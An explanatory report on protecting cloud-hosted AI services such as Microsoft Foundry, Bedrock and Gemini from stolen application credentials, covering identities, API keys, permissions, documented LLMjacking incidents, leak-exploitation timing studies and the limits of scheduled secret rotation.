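# Protecting cloud-hosted AI systems against stolen application credentials

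## Identities, credentials and permissions in cloud AI services

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud providers run large AI models in their own data centres. A customer's software sends requests over the network and receives the model's output. The provider needs to know whose request it is handling, for billing among other reasons, so the software attaches a credential, which is a string of characters or a small file that proves where the request comes from. Anyone who obtains a copy of the credential can attach it to their own requests, and the provider will normally treat those as the customer's.

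Security specialists call this identity-based initial access, in which an intruder signs in to a system with valid credentials instead of exploiting a software flaw. The provider's software may work as designed throughout. How far the intruder gets depends mostly on the customer's set-up: which identities its applications have, how they prove them, and what each identity may do.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

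Authentication establishes who is calling. Authorisation establishes what that caller may do.

An insurer might build an application that collects the documents on a claim, such as accident reports, repair estimates and solicitors' letters, sends them to a hosted model and shows the claims handler a one-page summary. Suppose the model runs on Microsoft Foundry, the service for AI models and agents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Authentication checks whether a request to Foundry really comes from the insurer's application. Authorisation determines whether the application may call the model and whether it may do anything else, such as delete the model or train a new version of it.

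The two checks fail in different ways. According to Microsoft, a caller with an invalid key or an expired token gets error 401, while a caller whose identity is in order but who lacks the necessary role gets error 403. (The official label of error 401 is "Unauthorized", which is unhelpful, since it reports a failure of authentication.)

The summariser needs an identity before it can authenticate. An identity used by software rather than a person is called a workload identity. Azure keeps these identities in Microsoft Entra ID, a directory and sign-in service in which each customer organisation has its own separate directory, or tenant. When the insurer's developers register the application there, registration normally creates two records. The first is the application object, which Microsoft describes as a template that exists only once in the world. The second is the service principal, which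 is the application's identity inside one directory and determines what the application can do there. The summariser has one of each, while a product that a software company sells to a hundred businesses has one application object and a service principal in every customer's directory.

An administrator then gives the service principal a role, which in Azure is a named collection of permissions. The role applies at a chosen scope, which Microsoft defines as the set of resources the assignment covers. In Foundry, the scope might be a whole Foundry resource (the top-level container, with its models and settings) or a single project inside it.

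### Credentials and the ordinary sign-in

A service principal is only a directory entry, so the summariser has to present a credential to show that it is the application the entry represents. The simplest credential is a client secret, a password-like string that the developers generate in Entra ID and copy into the application's configuration.

A certificate does the same job more safely. The developers register the certificate with Entra ID and leave the matching private key with the application, which uses the key to sign a short statement about itself. Entra ID checks the signature using the certificate, so the application never sends the key over the network. But the key is still stored on the insurer's server, and a thief who copies it can sign the same statements.

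With either credential, the summariser signs in through a standard procedure, the client credentials flow of the OAuth 2.0 protocol. Microsoft sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The summariser contacts Entra ID and sends the name of the insurer's directory, its own application ID, its client secret and the name of the service it wants to use.
2. Entra ID checks the secret and returns an access token, a short-lived pass. The token in Microsoft's sample response is valid for 3,599 seconds, one second short of an hour.
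3. The summariser sends the claim documents to the model and puts the token in the header of the request.
4. Foundry checks the token and the caller's roles, and runs the model if they allow it.
5. The summariser can use the same token for further calls. When it expires, the application goes back to step 1.

No person takes part in this flow. The token is a bearer token, so it works for whoever holds it. A thief who copies only the token has access until it expires, but one who copies the client secret can repeat step 1 to get new tokens for as long as the secret remains valid. The flow does not include a refresh token, the longer-lived credential that keeps people signed in to many websites, because an application with a secret does not need one.

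Google Cloud's credentials service does not let anyone use a short-lived token to obtain another for the same account, because otherwise an attacker could renew a stolen token indefinitely.

By default, Microsoft Entra ID issues a token for a service even when the application has no permissions on that service, and it leaves the permission check to the service. A successful sign-in in the logs therefore proves only that somebody presented a valid credential, not that they could do anything with the token.

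### Why software identities are harder to protect

Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* lists three ways workload identities differ from ordinary user accounts, and concludes that these differences put workload identities at higher risk of compromise.

Applications cannot perform multifactor authentication. If someone steals a claims handler's password, the sign-in page can still require a code from the handler's phone. The summariser has no phone and may run overnight with nobody there to answer a prompt, so its secret is its only proof of identity.

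Application identities often have no formal lifecycle. A company usually closes an employee's account when the employee leaves, but an application can fall out of use while its service principal, roles and secret stay in place. Google Cloud warns customers that they may lose track of what each account is for, and it offers a report on accounts that have not signed in for 90 days so that administrators can disable them.

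Unlike a person, who can memorise a password, an application has to read its secret from a file, a setting or a vault, where someone else might also read it. Managed identities remove much of this storage problem because the cloud platform creates and holds their credentials. Conditional access, which blocks sign-ins based on circumstances such as network location, partly makes up for the application's lack of a second authentication factor.

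### Control plane and data plane

Cloud providers divide the operations on a resource into control-plane operations, which manage the resource, and data-plane operations, which use it at runtime. An Azure role definition lists control-plane permissions as "actions" and data-plane permissions as "dataActions", so an administrator can grant one kind without the other.

Microsoft's list of control-plane operations in Foundry includes creating or deleting resources and projects, deploying a model, setting up connections to other services, assigning roles, rotating keys and configuring private networking. The insurer's administrators do these things occasionally, but the summariser should never need to.

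Four kinds of data-plane operation matter most when a credential goes astray.

- Inference is an ordinary call to a model, such as a chat completion or the conversion of text into numerical vectors for search. It is the only operation that the summariser performs.
- Agents are models that carry out tasks with the help of tools, for example by searching files or querying a database. Both building an agent and sending it messages belong to the data plane.
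- Evaluations are jobs that run a model or an agent against test cases and score the results.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data that the customer supplies.

In Foundry, building an agent counts as runtime use, so a role limited to the data plane can allow its holder to create agents as well as query models, which newcomers may not expect. If the insurer gives the summariser a general data-plane role for convenience, the application's credential will give access to agents and evaluations as well as the one model it calls.

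The control plane and the data plane are also not fully separate. Starting a fine-tuning job is a data-plane operation, but Microsoft classes deployment of the finished model as a control-plane operation, so a person who does both needs permissions on both planes. Listing a resource's API keys is a control-plane action, but the keys give access to the data plane, so an administrator who can read a key can use it to call the models even without runtime permissions.

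### API keys compared with tokens

An API key is a static string that belongs to the Foundry resource. The application attaches it to each request without first signing in to the directory or anywhere else. Developers like keys because they work in any programming language and take a minute to set up, but Microsoft recommends them only for prototypes and isolated tests. The main objections to keys concern scope, attribution and expiry.

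Roles cannot limit a key's access to its resource, so the insurer cannot issue a key that permits inference but forbids fine-tuning. A token, by contrast, carries the identity of the service principal, and Foundry applies whatever roles that identity has. Microsoft warns that a key gives "full access to the resource", but its compatibility table shows that the agents service and evaluations accept only Entra ID tokens. A stolen Foundry key would therefore reach inference and fine-tuning but not those two. A stolen token for a service principal with a very broad role could allow more harm than a stolen key.

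Attribution means knowing afterwards who made a call. In *Artificial authentication*, an analysis of Azure's service for OpenAI models, Graeber found that the logs always record an identity for calls made with an Entra ID token but never for calls made with an API key. If the summariser and two test programs share a key, an investigator cannot tell from the identity field which of them sent a suspicious request. Tokens help, but a thief who signs in with the summariser's secret appears in the log as the summariser, so the investigator can tell which credential to revoke but not who was using it.

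Keys and tokens seem to differ most in how long they last. An Azure key works until someone regenerates it, and Graeber reports that attackers in practice are more likely to go after keys for that reason. A token typically expires within an hour or so, but this limits the theft only if the thief has the token alone. By switching to tokens, the insurer has gained roles and a usable log, which are worth having, but where the application signs in with a client secret, the insurer still has a long-lived credential to protect.

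### The same things in other clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud have close counterparts to most of these objects, under names that overlap confusingly.

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service for hosted models | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
| Application's identity | Service principal | IAM role | Service account |
| Long-lived credential for that identity | Client secret or certificate | None for a role; an IAM user has access keys | Service account key |
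| Short-lived credential | Access token | Temporary security credentials | Access token |
| Key for direct calls to models | Foundry API key | Bedrock API key | Google Cloud API key |

IAM stands for identity and access management, the permission system in both AWS and Google Cloud. The most confusing term is "role". An Azure role is a set of permissions that an identity receives, whereas AWS defines an IAM role as an entity that has its own permissions and that a trusted application takes on to get temporary credentials. Google's platform also appears under its former name, Vertex AI, and Galileo's *Set up Gemini Enterprise credentials* uses both names.

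API keys differ between cloud providers. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work* describes two types. A short-term key lasts at most 12 hours, works only in the region where the customer generated it, and inherits the permissions of the identity that generated it, which makes it closer to an Azure access token than to an Azure key. A long-term key lasts until a date the customer sets, and AWS creates an IAM user behind it whose permissions the customer can edit. Bedrock keys are therefore tied to an identity's permissions, whereas Foundry keys ignore roles. Google's keys for its Gemini models are more like Azure's. Google Cloud recommends them only for testing and warns that someone else with the key can use the project's quota and access its tuned models and files, although customers can restrict what a key can be used for.

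A Google service account key is a private key that an application uses to sign in, like the private key paired with an Azure certificate. Google Cloud allows up to ten keys for each service account, and by default they never expire.

### Initial access and valid accounts in MITRE ATLAS

Defenders need common names for attacks as well as for credentials. *ATLAS* (2020), which the American non-profit MITRE still updates, is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts them by tactic (what attackers are trying to achieve) and technique (how they try to achieve it).

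Initial Access is the tactic of gaining a first foothold in the system. Valid Accounts is one technique for doing this, in which the attacker obtains and abuses the credentials of an existing account. ATLAS mentions usernames, passwords and API keys for AI services. It does not mention client secrets by name, but a stolen client secret fits the description. ATLAS labels the technique "Realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents, and links it to the technique of the same name in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems. The cloud entry in ATT&CK, *Valid Accounts*, expressly covers accounts that an organisation sets up for services as well as for people.

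ATLAS has a separate tactic for AI Model Access, which ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to use through an API. When an attacker has to work through a company's network to reach a model, the two tactics are distinct stages. With a cloud-hosted model, an attacker can achieve both with a single request using the insurer's stolen API key.

MITRE classifies stolen application access tokens separately, under *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, along with items such as password hashes. The entry describes attackers using this material to move between systems and bypass normal access controls. It adds that AI services are vulnerable to the technique because users commonly access them with such material. The distinction matters to the insurer because replacing the summariser's client secret stops a thief from obtaining new tokens but does not invalidate tokens the thief already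 holds.

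## How a stolen credential becomes a call to a model

A thief who copies the summariser's client secret must still find out what it gives access to, then either call a model the insurer has already deployed or, if the permissions allow it, deploy one. How far the thief gets depends largely on choices the insurer made before the theft.

### From the leak to the model

The attack begins when a credential leaks, for example because a developer commits a configuration file to a public repository or malware copies the file from a laptop. An API key is easier for an attacker to use than a client secret because it often works by itself. A client secret works only with the application ID and the directory name, but developers often keep all three in the same file, so they leak together.

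Next the thief tests the credential. The provider's error codes distinguish an invalid credential from a valid one that lacks the right role. Some thieves keep these tests very small to avoid setting off the victim's alerts.

A thief with a stolen credential can reach a model directly or through the cloud account's management functions. The direct route needs only data-plane permissions. If the credential allows inference and the victim has a model running, the thief can send it prompts at the victim's expense. The only change in the victim's account is the volume of use.

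The management route needs control-plane permissions. With them, a thief who cannot call a model may still be able to read a resource's API keys, deploy a model, switch on an AI service that the victim never used, or create a new identity with better permissions. These steps take longer and leave more traces in the administrative logs, but they can give the thief lasting access. If the insurer replaces the leaked client secret, any API key the thief has already copied and any identity the thief has created will still work.

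### What the insurer's permissions decide

If a credential for the summariser leaks, the outcome depends on the type of credential and on what the insurer has allowed the application's service principal to do, as the table shows.

| What leaks | What the insurer has permitted | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry API key | Makes no difference, because roles do not limit keys | Call any model on the resource and start fine-tuning jobs, but not use agents or evaluations |
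| Access token | Any set of roles | Whatever the summariser can do on that service, until the token expires |
| Client secret | No role in Foundry | Sign in and get a token, after which Foundry refuses every call with error 403 |
| Client secret | Inference only | Call the models that the insurer has deployed |
| Client secret | All data-plane operations | Call models, build agents, run evaluations and start fine-tuning jobs |
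| Client secret | Listing API keys | Read a key and call the models with it, even without runtime permissions |
| Client secret | Deploying models | Add models that the insurer never chose, though calling them takes a key or a runtime role |
| Client secret | Assigning roles | Give the stolen identity whichever of these permissions it lacks |

If the stolen credential permits only inference, which is all the summariser needs, the thief can spend the insurer's money up to its quota, the limit on how much of a model a customer may use in a given time. The thief cannot use it to retrieve the accident reports and solicitors' letters that the application sent the day before, because an inference call returns only an answer to what the caller sends.

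Service principals are usually given management permissions by accident. A developer building the summariser has to deploy a model at some point, so they might give the service principal a management role for an afternoon's testing and forget to remove it. If that role includes permission to list keys, the insurer's careful choice of runtime roles no longer protects the insurer.

The role's scope also affects what the thief can do. If the forgotten role covers only the summariser's own Foundry resource, the thief can deploy extra models there, perhaps including some much more expensive than the one the insurer uses. If it covers the whole Azure subscription (the container Azure uses to group and bill a customer's resources), the thief can create new AI resources in places nobody at the insurer is monitoring.

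An attacker ran into these limits in May 2026. According to Business Standard's *LLMJacking* (2026), the attacker, whom the security company CrowdStrike was tracking, could not access the victim's models until they had raised the permissions on the stolen identity.

### Where credentials leak

The best figures on leaked secrets are for public code. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, scans public commits, the saved changes that developers publish on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets added in public commits in 2025, including API keys, passwords and certificates. That was 34% more than the year before, the largest annual rise GitGuardian has recorded.

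Public commits also grew over the same period, by 43% to about 1.94 billion. The number of leaked secrets per thousand commits therefore fell slightly, from roughly 16 to 15, so developers were not obviously getting more careless. But leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%, nearly twice the growth in commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). GitGuardian also found that commits written with the help of an AI assistant were twice as likely to leak a secret as commits in general.

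These figures count exposed secrets, whether or not anyone stole or used them, and the total covers every kind of service, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Even so, a thief looking for AI credentials has plenty of places to start without breaking into anything.

A harmless string can become a credential after it is published. Developers have long put certain Google API keys in public web pages, where the keys only identified a project for billing. If someone later enabled the Gemini API in the same project, the old keys also began to work for Google's Gemini models, and the owner got no warning. By enabling the API, the owner's staff performed the control-plane step that a thief would otherwise have needed. Briefly's *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* reports that researchers found 2,863 live keys of this kind on the public internet.

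Logs can also expose keys. An application that logs failed requests in full may record the key in the request header. If the team later publishes those logs, perhaps alongside a model on a model-sharing hub, it publishes the key too.

Developers' own computers hold many of the same secrets. Malware has stolen passwords from web browsers for years, but newer versions target the settings files of AI tools, which often contain paid API keys in plain text. This finding comes from a September 2026 Google report, which ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026) describes in detail.

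One leaked credential often leads to others. A GitHub personal access token lets software act on GitHub as a particular developer, so a stolen token can give access to private repositories. Companies tend to be less strict about secrets in code that they believe outsiders cannot see. Breaking into an AI gateway can also expose several credentials, because a gateway often holds the keys for more than one model provider.

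### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139 is an example of the direct route. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make content that broke the rules of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Azure customers access to OpenAI's models. It sued in a federal court in Virginia that December, before it knew the defendants' names. The case became public in January 2025, and in February Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reported.

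According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network's members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources and used them to sign in to AI services, so they did not need to break into the customers' own networks.

Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) divides the defendants into suppliers and users. Microsoft alleges that the suppliers controlled stolen keys, software for making images, and reverse proxies. A reverse proxy here is a server that takes a user's request, forwards it to the AI service with a stolen credential attached, and returns the result. The user never sees the credential, so the supplier can sell the same access many times. Some of these proxies also worked with other companies' AI services, and one defendant's version appears to have used stolen Google keys.

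Microsoft alleges that the users made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The complaint covers seven users, three of whom gained access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's terms. Some people may have only wanted to use a model without paying for it.

Microsoft left two Americans unnamed, one in Illinois and one in Florida, because of pending criminal investigations, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. It also dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, while keeping the right to refile them, to avoid complications if civil and criminal cases ran at the same time. The complaint's account of who did what is Microsoft's allegation, not a court's finding.

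For the insurer, the equivalent would be a Foundry API key in a public repository. Better roles for the summariser would not help. The insurer could protect itself only by keeping the key out of public code, invalidating it before someone used it, or having no key.

### The resale trade in 2026

Researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig gave such thefts the name LLMjacking in May 2024, after they found intruders using stolen AWS credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) reported. (LLM stands for large language model.)

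Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is the largest published set of cases. Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, released it on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had responded to several such incidents that year at financial services, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Attackers most often got in with stolen cloud credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). These included service account keys, GitHub tokens and active session tokens, which keep a person signed in.

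In one case, a service account key that the victim had set up wrongly let intruders into a cloud server, and from there they got to an AI API. Mandiant tracks these intruders as UNC6993. They also tricked people with a bogus registration page for a community of AI users, where visitors pasted in data that included a live access token. The token came from a sign-in the visitor had already completed, so the group didn't need a password or multifactor code.

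According to a Google passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, UNC6993 obtained keys to an AI API, tried to create more keys and enable related services in victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Where those attempts succeeded, the stolen credentials must have had management permissions that an application like the summariser never needs.

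In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off when the intruder arrived, and the intruder used stolen keys to turn them on. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) had already described attackers moving from models that were available in an account to trying to enable others. Even a business that uses no AI models can therefore receive a very large bill for them if it has a cloud account, as Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) points out.

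Some intruders also created backdoor accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. Another attacker signed victims up to pay-as-you-go terms for premium models, and repeatedly created and deleted service accounts to get past rate limits. One attacker exploited a flaw in the AI gateway LiteLLM to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. A company that revoked only the first stolen key would have left these newer accounts and credentials in place.

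One group often steals the access and another sells it. Google and Mandiant describe this division of labour, in which the seller runs an "LLM Mixer", a gateway that pools access stolen from many victims, resells it to subscribers and measures how much each one uses. A subscriber's requests might go through one victim's account in the morning and another's in the afternoon.

One mixer, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google concluded from the price that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. A low price alone is weak evidence, because a reseller could pass off cheap models as expensive ones. But Jet Night also announced several outages to its customers, which is consistent with victims discovering the thefts and revoking their keys.

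The bill in one case supports Google's conclusion. An actor who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. If those calls account for the whole bill, they cost just under $2 each. That is a lot for one call, and it suggests users were processing long documents or running agents more than chatting casually. Jet Night would have had to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover such a bill itself.

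The study shows how severe a theft can be but doesn't measure how often thefts happen. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, so the published figures describe large cases that Google selected and can't be used as averages. Evidence of the trend comes mostly from the impressions of people who handle the cases. Jamie Collier of Google's Threat Intelligence Group told reporters in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year and now saw a whole ecosystem, according to Infor.pl. Google also reported in September that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled during 2026.

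Resellers also sell access to servers that accept requests from anyone because their owners never set up authentication. Protecting stored credentials does not secure these servers. *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (Techzine, 2026) reports that decoy servers run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, and that a marketplace connected with the campaign sold access at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

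### Cost and lost quota

Cost is the best documented harm. In 2024 Sysdig estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Two years later Infosecurity Magazine reported that Mandiant's cases included charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. A stolen model credential can produce a large bill within hours. Mandiant contrasts this with cryptojacking, the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers, which uses up resources gradually.

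The bill is usually a by-product of the thief using the stolen access or reselling it. CrowdStrike also describes attackers who deliberately run up AI charges to hurt the victim, which it calls cost harvesting. The insurer's accounts department would find it hard to tell the two apart.

A thief who uses up the insurer's quota can also keep the insurer from using its own model. The provider would start refusing the summariser's requests, and claims handlers would have to go back to reading whole files. Sysdig warned of this in 2024. In one of the cases in Google's study, an attacker drained a victim's quotas to serve the customers of a resale service called newapi.pro. The published accounts do not describe how this affected the victim's business, so disruption there is likely but not documented.

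Quotas do not reliably cap the cost either, because an intruder with management permissions can request an increase. In a case from Google's September report, an intruder requested a larger quota of the specialised processors that run AI models.

### Prohibited content

The images in the Storm-2139 case are the clearest evidence of this harm. The harm falls first on the people in the images, who have no connection with the customer whose key was used to make them. The customer may have trouble too, because the requests carry its credential and the provider records them under its account. If several of the insurer's programs share the stolen API key, the insurer will struggle to show that none of them sent the requests.

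It is less clear whether customers have suffered for it. A provider might suspend the insurer's account while it investigates, which would stop the summariser just as an exhausted quota would, but Microsoft's complaint presents the customers as victims. ITmedia suggests that criminals could also use a hijacked model to prepare attacks on other companies, making the account holder an unwitting accomplice.

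### Exposed data

Intruders have reached victims' data in cases where the stolen credential opened more than a model. The example in Google's September report began with a GitHub personal access token that a developer had exposed by mistake. As ITmedia tells it, the intruder used the token to get into the victim's Google Cloud environment and then:

1. enabled Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, and started powerful rented servers;
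2. set up an AI gateway that was open to the internet;
3. created a service account with permission to edit resources and took a copy of its key, so as to be able to return;
4. searched the company's data warehouse for tables that held API keys and other credentials;
5. ran an AI system that retrieved and processed the victim's own data.

The intruder was using the victim's money, computers and data at the same time. Most of these steps required control-plane permissions, and none exploited a flaw in an AI model. In one of the November cases, an intruder also searched data warehouse tables for administrator passwords and sensitive columns, and performed the kind of storage operations that Google associates with data theft.

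There is less evidence for thieves who hold only a model credential. Briefly reports that one of the exposed Google keys would let an attacker read uploaded files and cached data, but this isn't evidence that anyone did. Techzine likewise lists customer information and source code among the data that could leak through a model's context, the material an application supplies along with a prompt. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that attackers are targeting companies' proprietary AI assets. These can include fine-tuned models, training data and the private instructions a company writes for its models. The insurer's exposure depends on how much of this it keeps behind the same credential.

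The summariser currently sends each claim to the model and stores nothing there, so a thief with an inference-only credential would find little to read. A thief with a Foundry API key could find more if the insurer uploaded a few thousand old claims to fine-tune a model, because the key also gives access to fine-tuning. If the insurer built an agent that could search the claims archive, a thief with permission to send the agent messages could ask it about the claims.

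## Secret rotation

A thief's copy of the summariser's client secret works for as long as the original does. Secret rotation replaces a secret with a new one and invalidates the old one. Every copy of the old secret then stops working, including copies the insurer doesn't know about.

Rotation overlaps with expiry and revocation. A credential that expires stops working on a date fixed in advance, whether or not anyone has prepared a replacement. If the insurer's developers forget the date, the summariser stops too. Revocation ends access before that date, usually because somebody suspects a theft, and it needs no replacement. Microsoft's method for revoking a Foundry API key is to rotate it, so rotation and revocation are the same for these keys. For an identity in Entra ID, Microsoft's method is to remove the role or disable the service principal.

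A company can rotate a secret on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a leak or the departure of someone who knew the secret. Hardly anyone disputes the need to rotate after a leak, but scheduled rotation is more controversial.

### Changing a secret without an outage

If an administrator replaced the only key that the summariser could use, every request would fail until the developers had updated the application. Cloud providers avoid this by letting two credentials work at once. A Foundry resource has two API keys, and a changeover goes like this:

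1. While the summariser is using key 1, an administrator regenerates key 2, in case someone copied it earlier.
2. The developers put the new key 2 in the application's configuration and restart it.
3. They check that nothing else still uses key 1.
4. The administrator regenerates key 1, and its old value stops working.

At the next rotation, the team switches from key 2 back to key 1. Step 3 is awkward because the logs don't show who is using a key. If two test programs share key 1 with the summariser, they may only find out when those programs break.

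A service principal can hold several client secrets, each with its own ID and expiry date. To rotate a secret, the developers add a new one, switch the summariser to it, check that the old one is no longer in use, and then delete it. The check is easier than with API keys because Entra ID's sign-in logs record which secret an application used. AWS lets an IAM user have two access keys at a time, so these can be rotated the same way.

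During the overlap, a thief can use the old secret just as the application can. This matters little in a routine rotation, but after a known leak, the insurer might prefer to replace the secret at once and accept a few minutes without summaries.

### What survives a rotation

Teams often add a new secret and never delete the old one, because the application works and they have no reason to go back. Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked secrets, reported in *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) that it had rechecked 10,616 AWS keys in August 2026 and found that 88% still worked. All of the keys had surfaced in public over the previous four years. Truffle could read the creation dates of 2,903 working keys, and half of those were more than five years old. Only 398 of the 2,903 (13.7%) had a newer key alongside. Those 398 look like unfinished rotations,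 although in some cases the newer key may serve another program or belong to an intruder.

The figures probably overstate neglect at working businesses. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle could read, the median bill for July was three cents, which suggests that the typical account was an abandoned experiment. But GitGuardian found similar neglect across all kinds of secrets. Of the valid secrets it detected in 2022, 64% still worked four years later, which it attributes to fear of outages.

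AWS quarantines some leaked keys, which limits what they can be used for but does not stop anyone from signing in with them. It had quarantined 929 of the 7,590 working user keys that Truffle examined, but their owners had not removed them. AWS had quarantined 112 of those keys at least three years earlier.

Credentials that an intruder has added also survive rotation. Security Arsenal describes a case in which an intruder created new access keys for existing IAM users. An extra client secret on a service principal would be easy to overlook because it looks like an unfinished rotation. The insurer therefore needs to check every credential on the identity, not just the one it is replacing.

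Access tokens that a thief already holds also remain valid after rotation, but only until they expire. Microsoft notes that token lifetime also matters when a customer removes a role or disables a service principal.

In March 2026, attackers exploited an incomplete credential rotation at Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, a free program that many software teams run automatically to check their code for known flaws. The attackers had stolen a privileged access token from Trivy's automated build system in late February. Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials but missed some, according to its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a version of Trivy that stole secrets, including cloud credentials, from the machines that ran it. Microsoft (2026) also traces the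 attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

The timing of the rotation may have mattered as much as the gaps in it. According to the attack's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, Aqua Security did not revoke all the credentials at once. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* reports that the changeover took a few days, and that the attackers may have used a token that still worked during that time to read the new secrets.

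Aqua Security contained the March attack within about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published further malicious copies of Trivy, along with some of the company's internal code. Two days later the campaign reached LiteLLM, the AI gateway, according to Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

### How soon thieves try a leaked key

The protection a rotation schedule provides depends on how quickly thieves use the credentials they find. Several researchers have measured this by deliberately leaking working AWS keys and watching who used them.

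Entro Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for software identities, ran the experiment most directly concerned with AI. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes how the team posted working keys in public GitHub repositories, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and on Reddit, and recorded every attempt to use them. The first attempt came an average of 17 minutes after a key was posted, and the fastest came after 9 minutes. At first, one attacker looked up how much the account was spending, and another checked which AI models were available. Attackers then made hundreds of attempts to run models, all of which failed because Entro had limited the keys' permissions.

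Cabra says that Entro set up "a few dedicated AWS environments" but does not give the number of keys or break the average down by site. If there were only a handful of keys, one slow discovery could have changed the average a lot.

A broader test by Clutch Security suggests that how quickly attackers use an exposed key depends heavily on the site where it appears. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that attackers used keys from GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, and keys from Pastebin and two other sites within several hours. Keys on Reddit, GitLab and five other sites went unused for between one and five days. Nobody used the keys on npm, a large library of JavaScript packages, or those in private code snippets. Entro's average of 17 minutes is hard to reconcile with Clutch's results for Pastebin and Reddit, so it may mostly reflect GitHub.

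A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center also saw attempts to use leaked keys within minutes on GitHub but only after days elsewhere. Most earlier experiments used GitHub, according to ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*. Thieves watch that site closely, so the very short times may not apply to other sites.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026), Codatus put one AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories and made them public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first use came after 6 minutes, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, 38 of them after the repository was private again, so hiding a leaked file is no substitute for replacing the secret. AWS quarantined keys between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure.

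*Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports the shortest times, using AWS keys planted on a decoy AI server. In six cases, someone used a key between 30 and 105 seconds after an intruder read it. A seventh took 37 minutes. These times are not directly comparable with Entro's, because they are measured from when an intruder read the key, not from when the key first became public. Attempts to use one stolen key continued for at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts shut the server down.

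The first use of a leaked key is not always theft, and the expensive use may come later. Of the 139 uses that Codatus recorded, 126 came from one operation that only checked whether the keys worked, and another 8 came from a host running a secret scanner. The security company Permiso leaked a key for an Amazon Bedrock account on GitHub and saw attempts to use it within minutes, but SC Media reported that large-scale use of the models began only about 40 days later. That delay is the best experimental evidence for scheduled rotation.

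### What a schedule can achieve

Suppose the insurer rotates a secret every *T* days, and a leak is equally likely at any moment in that period. The secret's remaining life is then equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*, with an average of *T*/2. If a thief first tries the secret after a delay *d*, the attempt fails only when the remaining life is shorter than *d*, which has probability *d*/*T*. The chance that the stolen secret still works is therefore

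P = 1 − *d*/*T*, for *d* less than *T*.

If the delay is at least as long as the rotation period, the chance is zero. The table applies the formula to Entro's average delay, the longest delay before first use in Clutch's test, and the 40 days before heavy use began in Permiso's test.

| Rotation period | Works after 17 minutes | Works after 5 days | Works after 40 days | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
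| 90 days | 99.99% | 94% | 56% | 45 days |
| 30 days | 99.96% | 83% | 0% | 15 days |
| 24 hours | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 72% | 0% | 0% | 30 minutes |

If a thief first tries a stolen credential after 17 minutes, moving from quarterly to daily rotation takes a great deal of work and raises the chance that the attempt fails by only about one percentage point. The insurer would have to rotate every 34 minutes to make that first attempt fail half the time. Schedules that short are practical only when a platform renews credentials automatically.

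Daily rotation cuts the average remaining life of a leaked secret from 45 days to 12 hours (last column). Thieves can still run up large charges for AI models in 12 hours. Scheduled rotation therefore shortens misuse but rarely prevents it when thieves act quickly.

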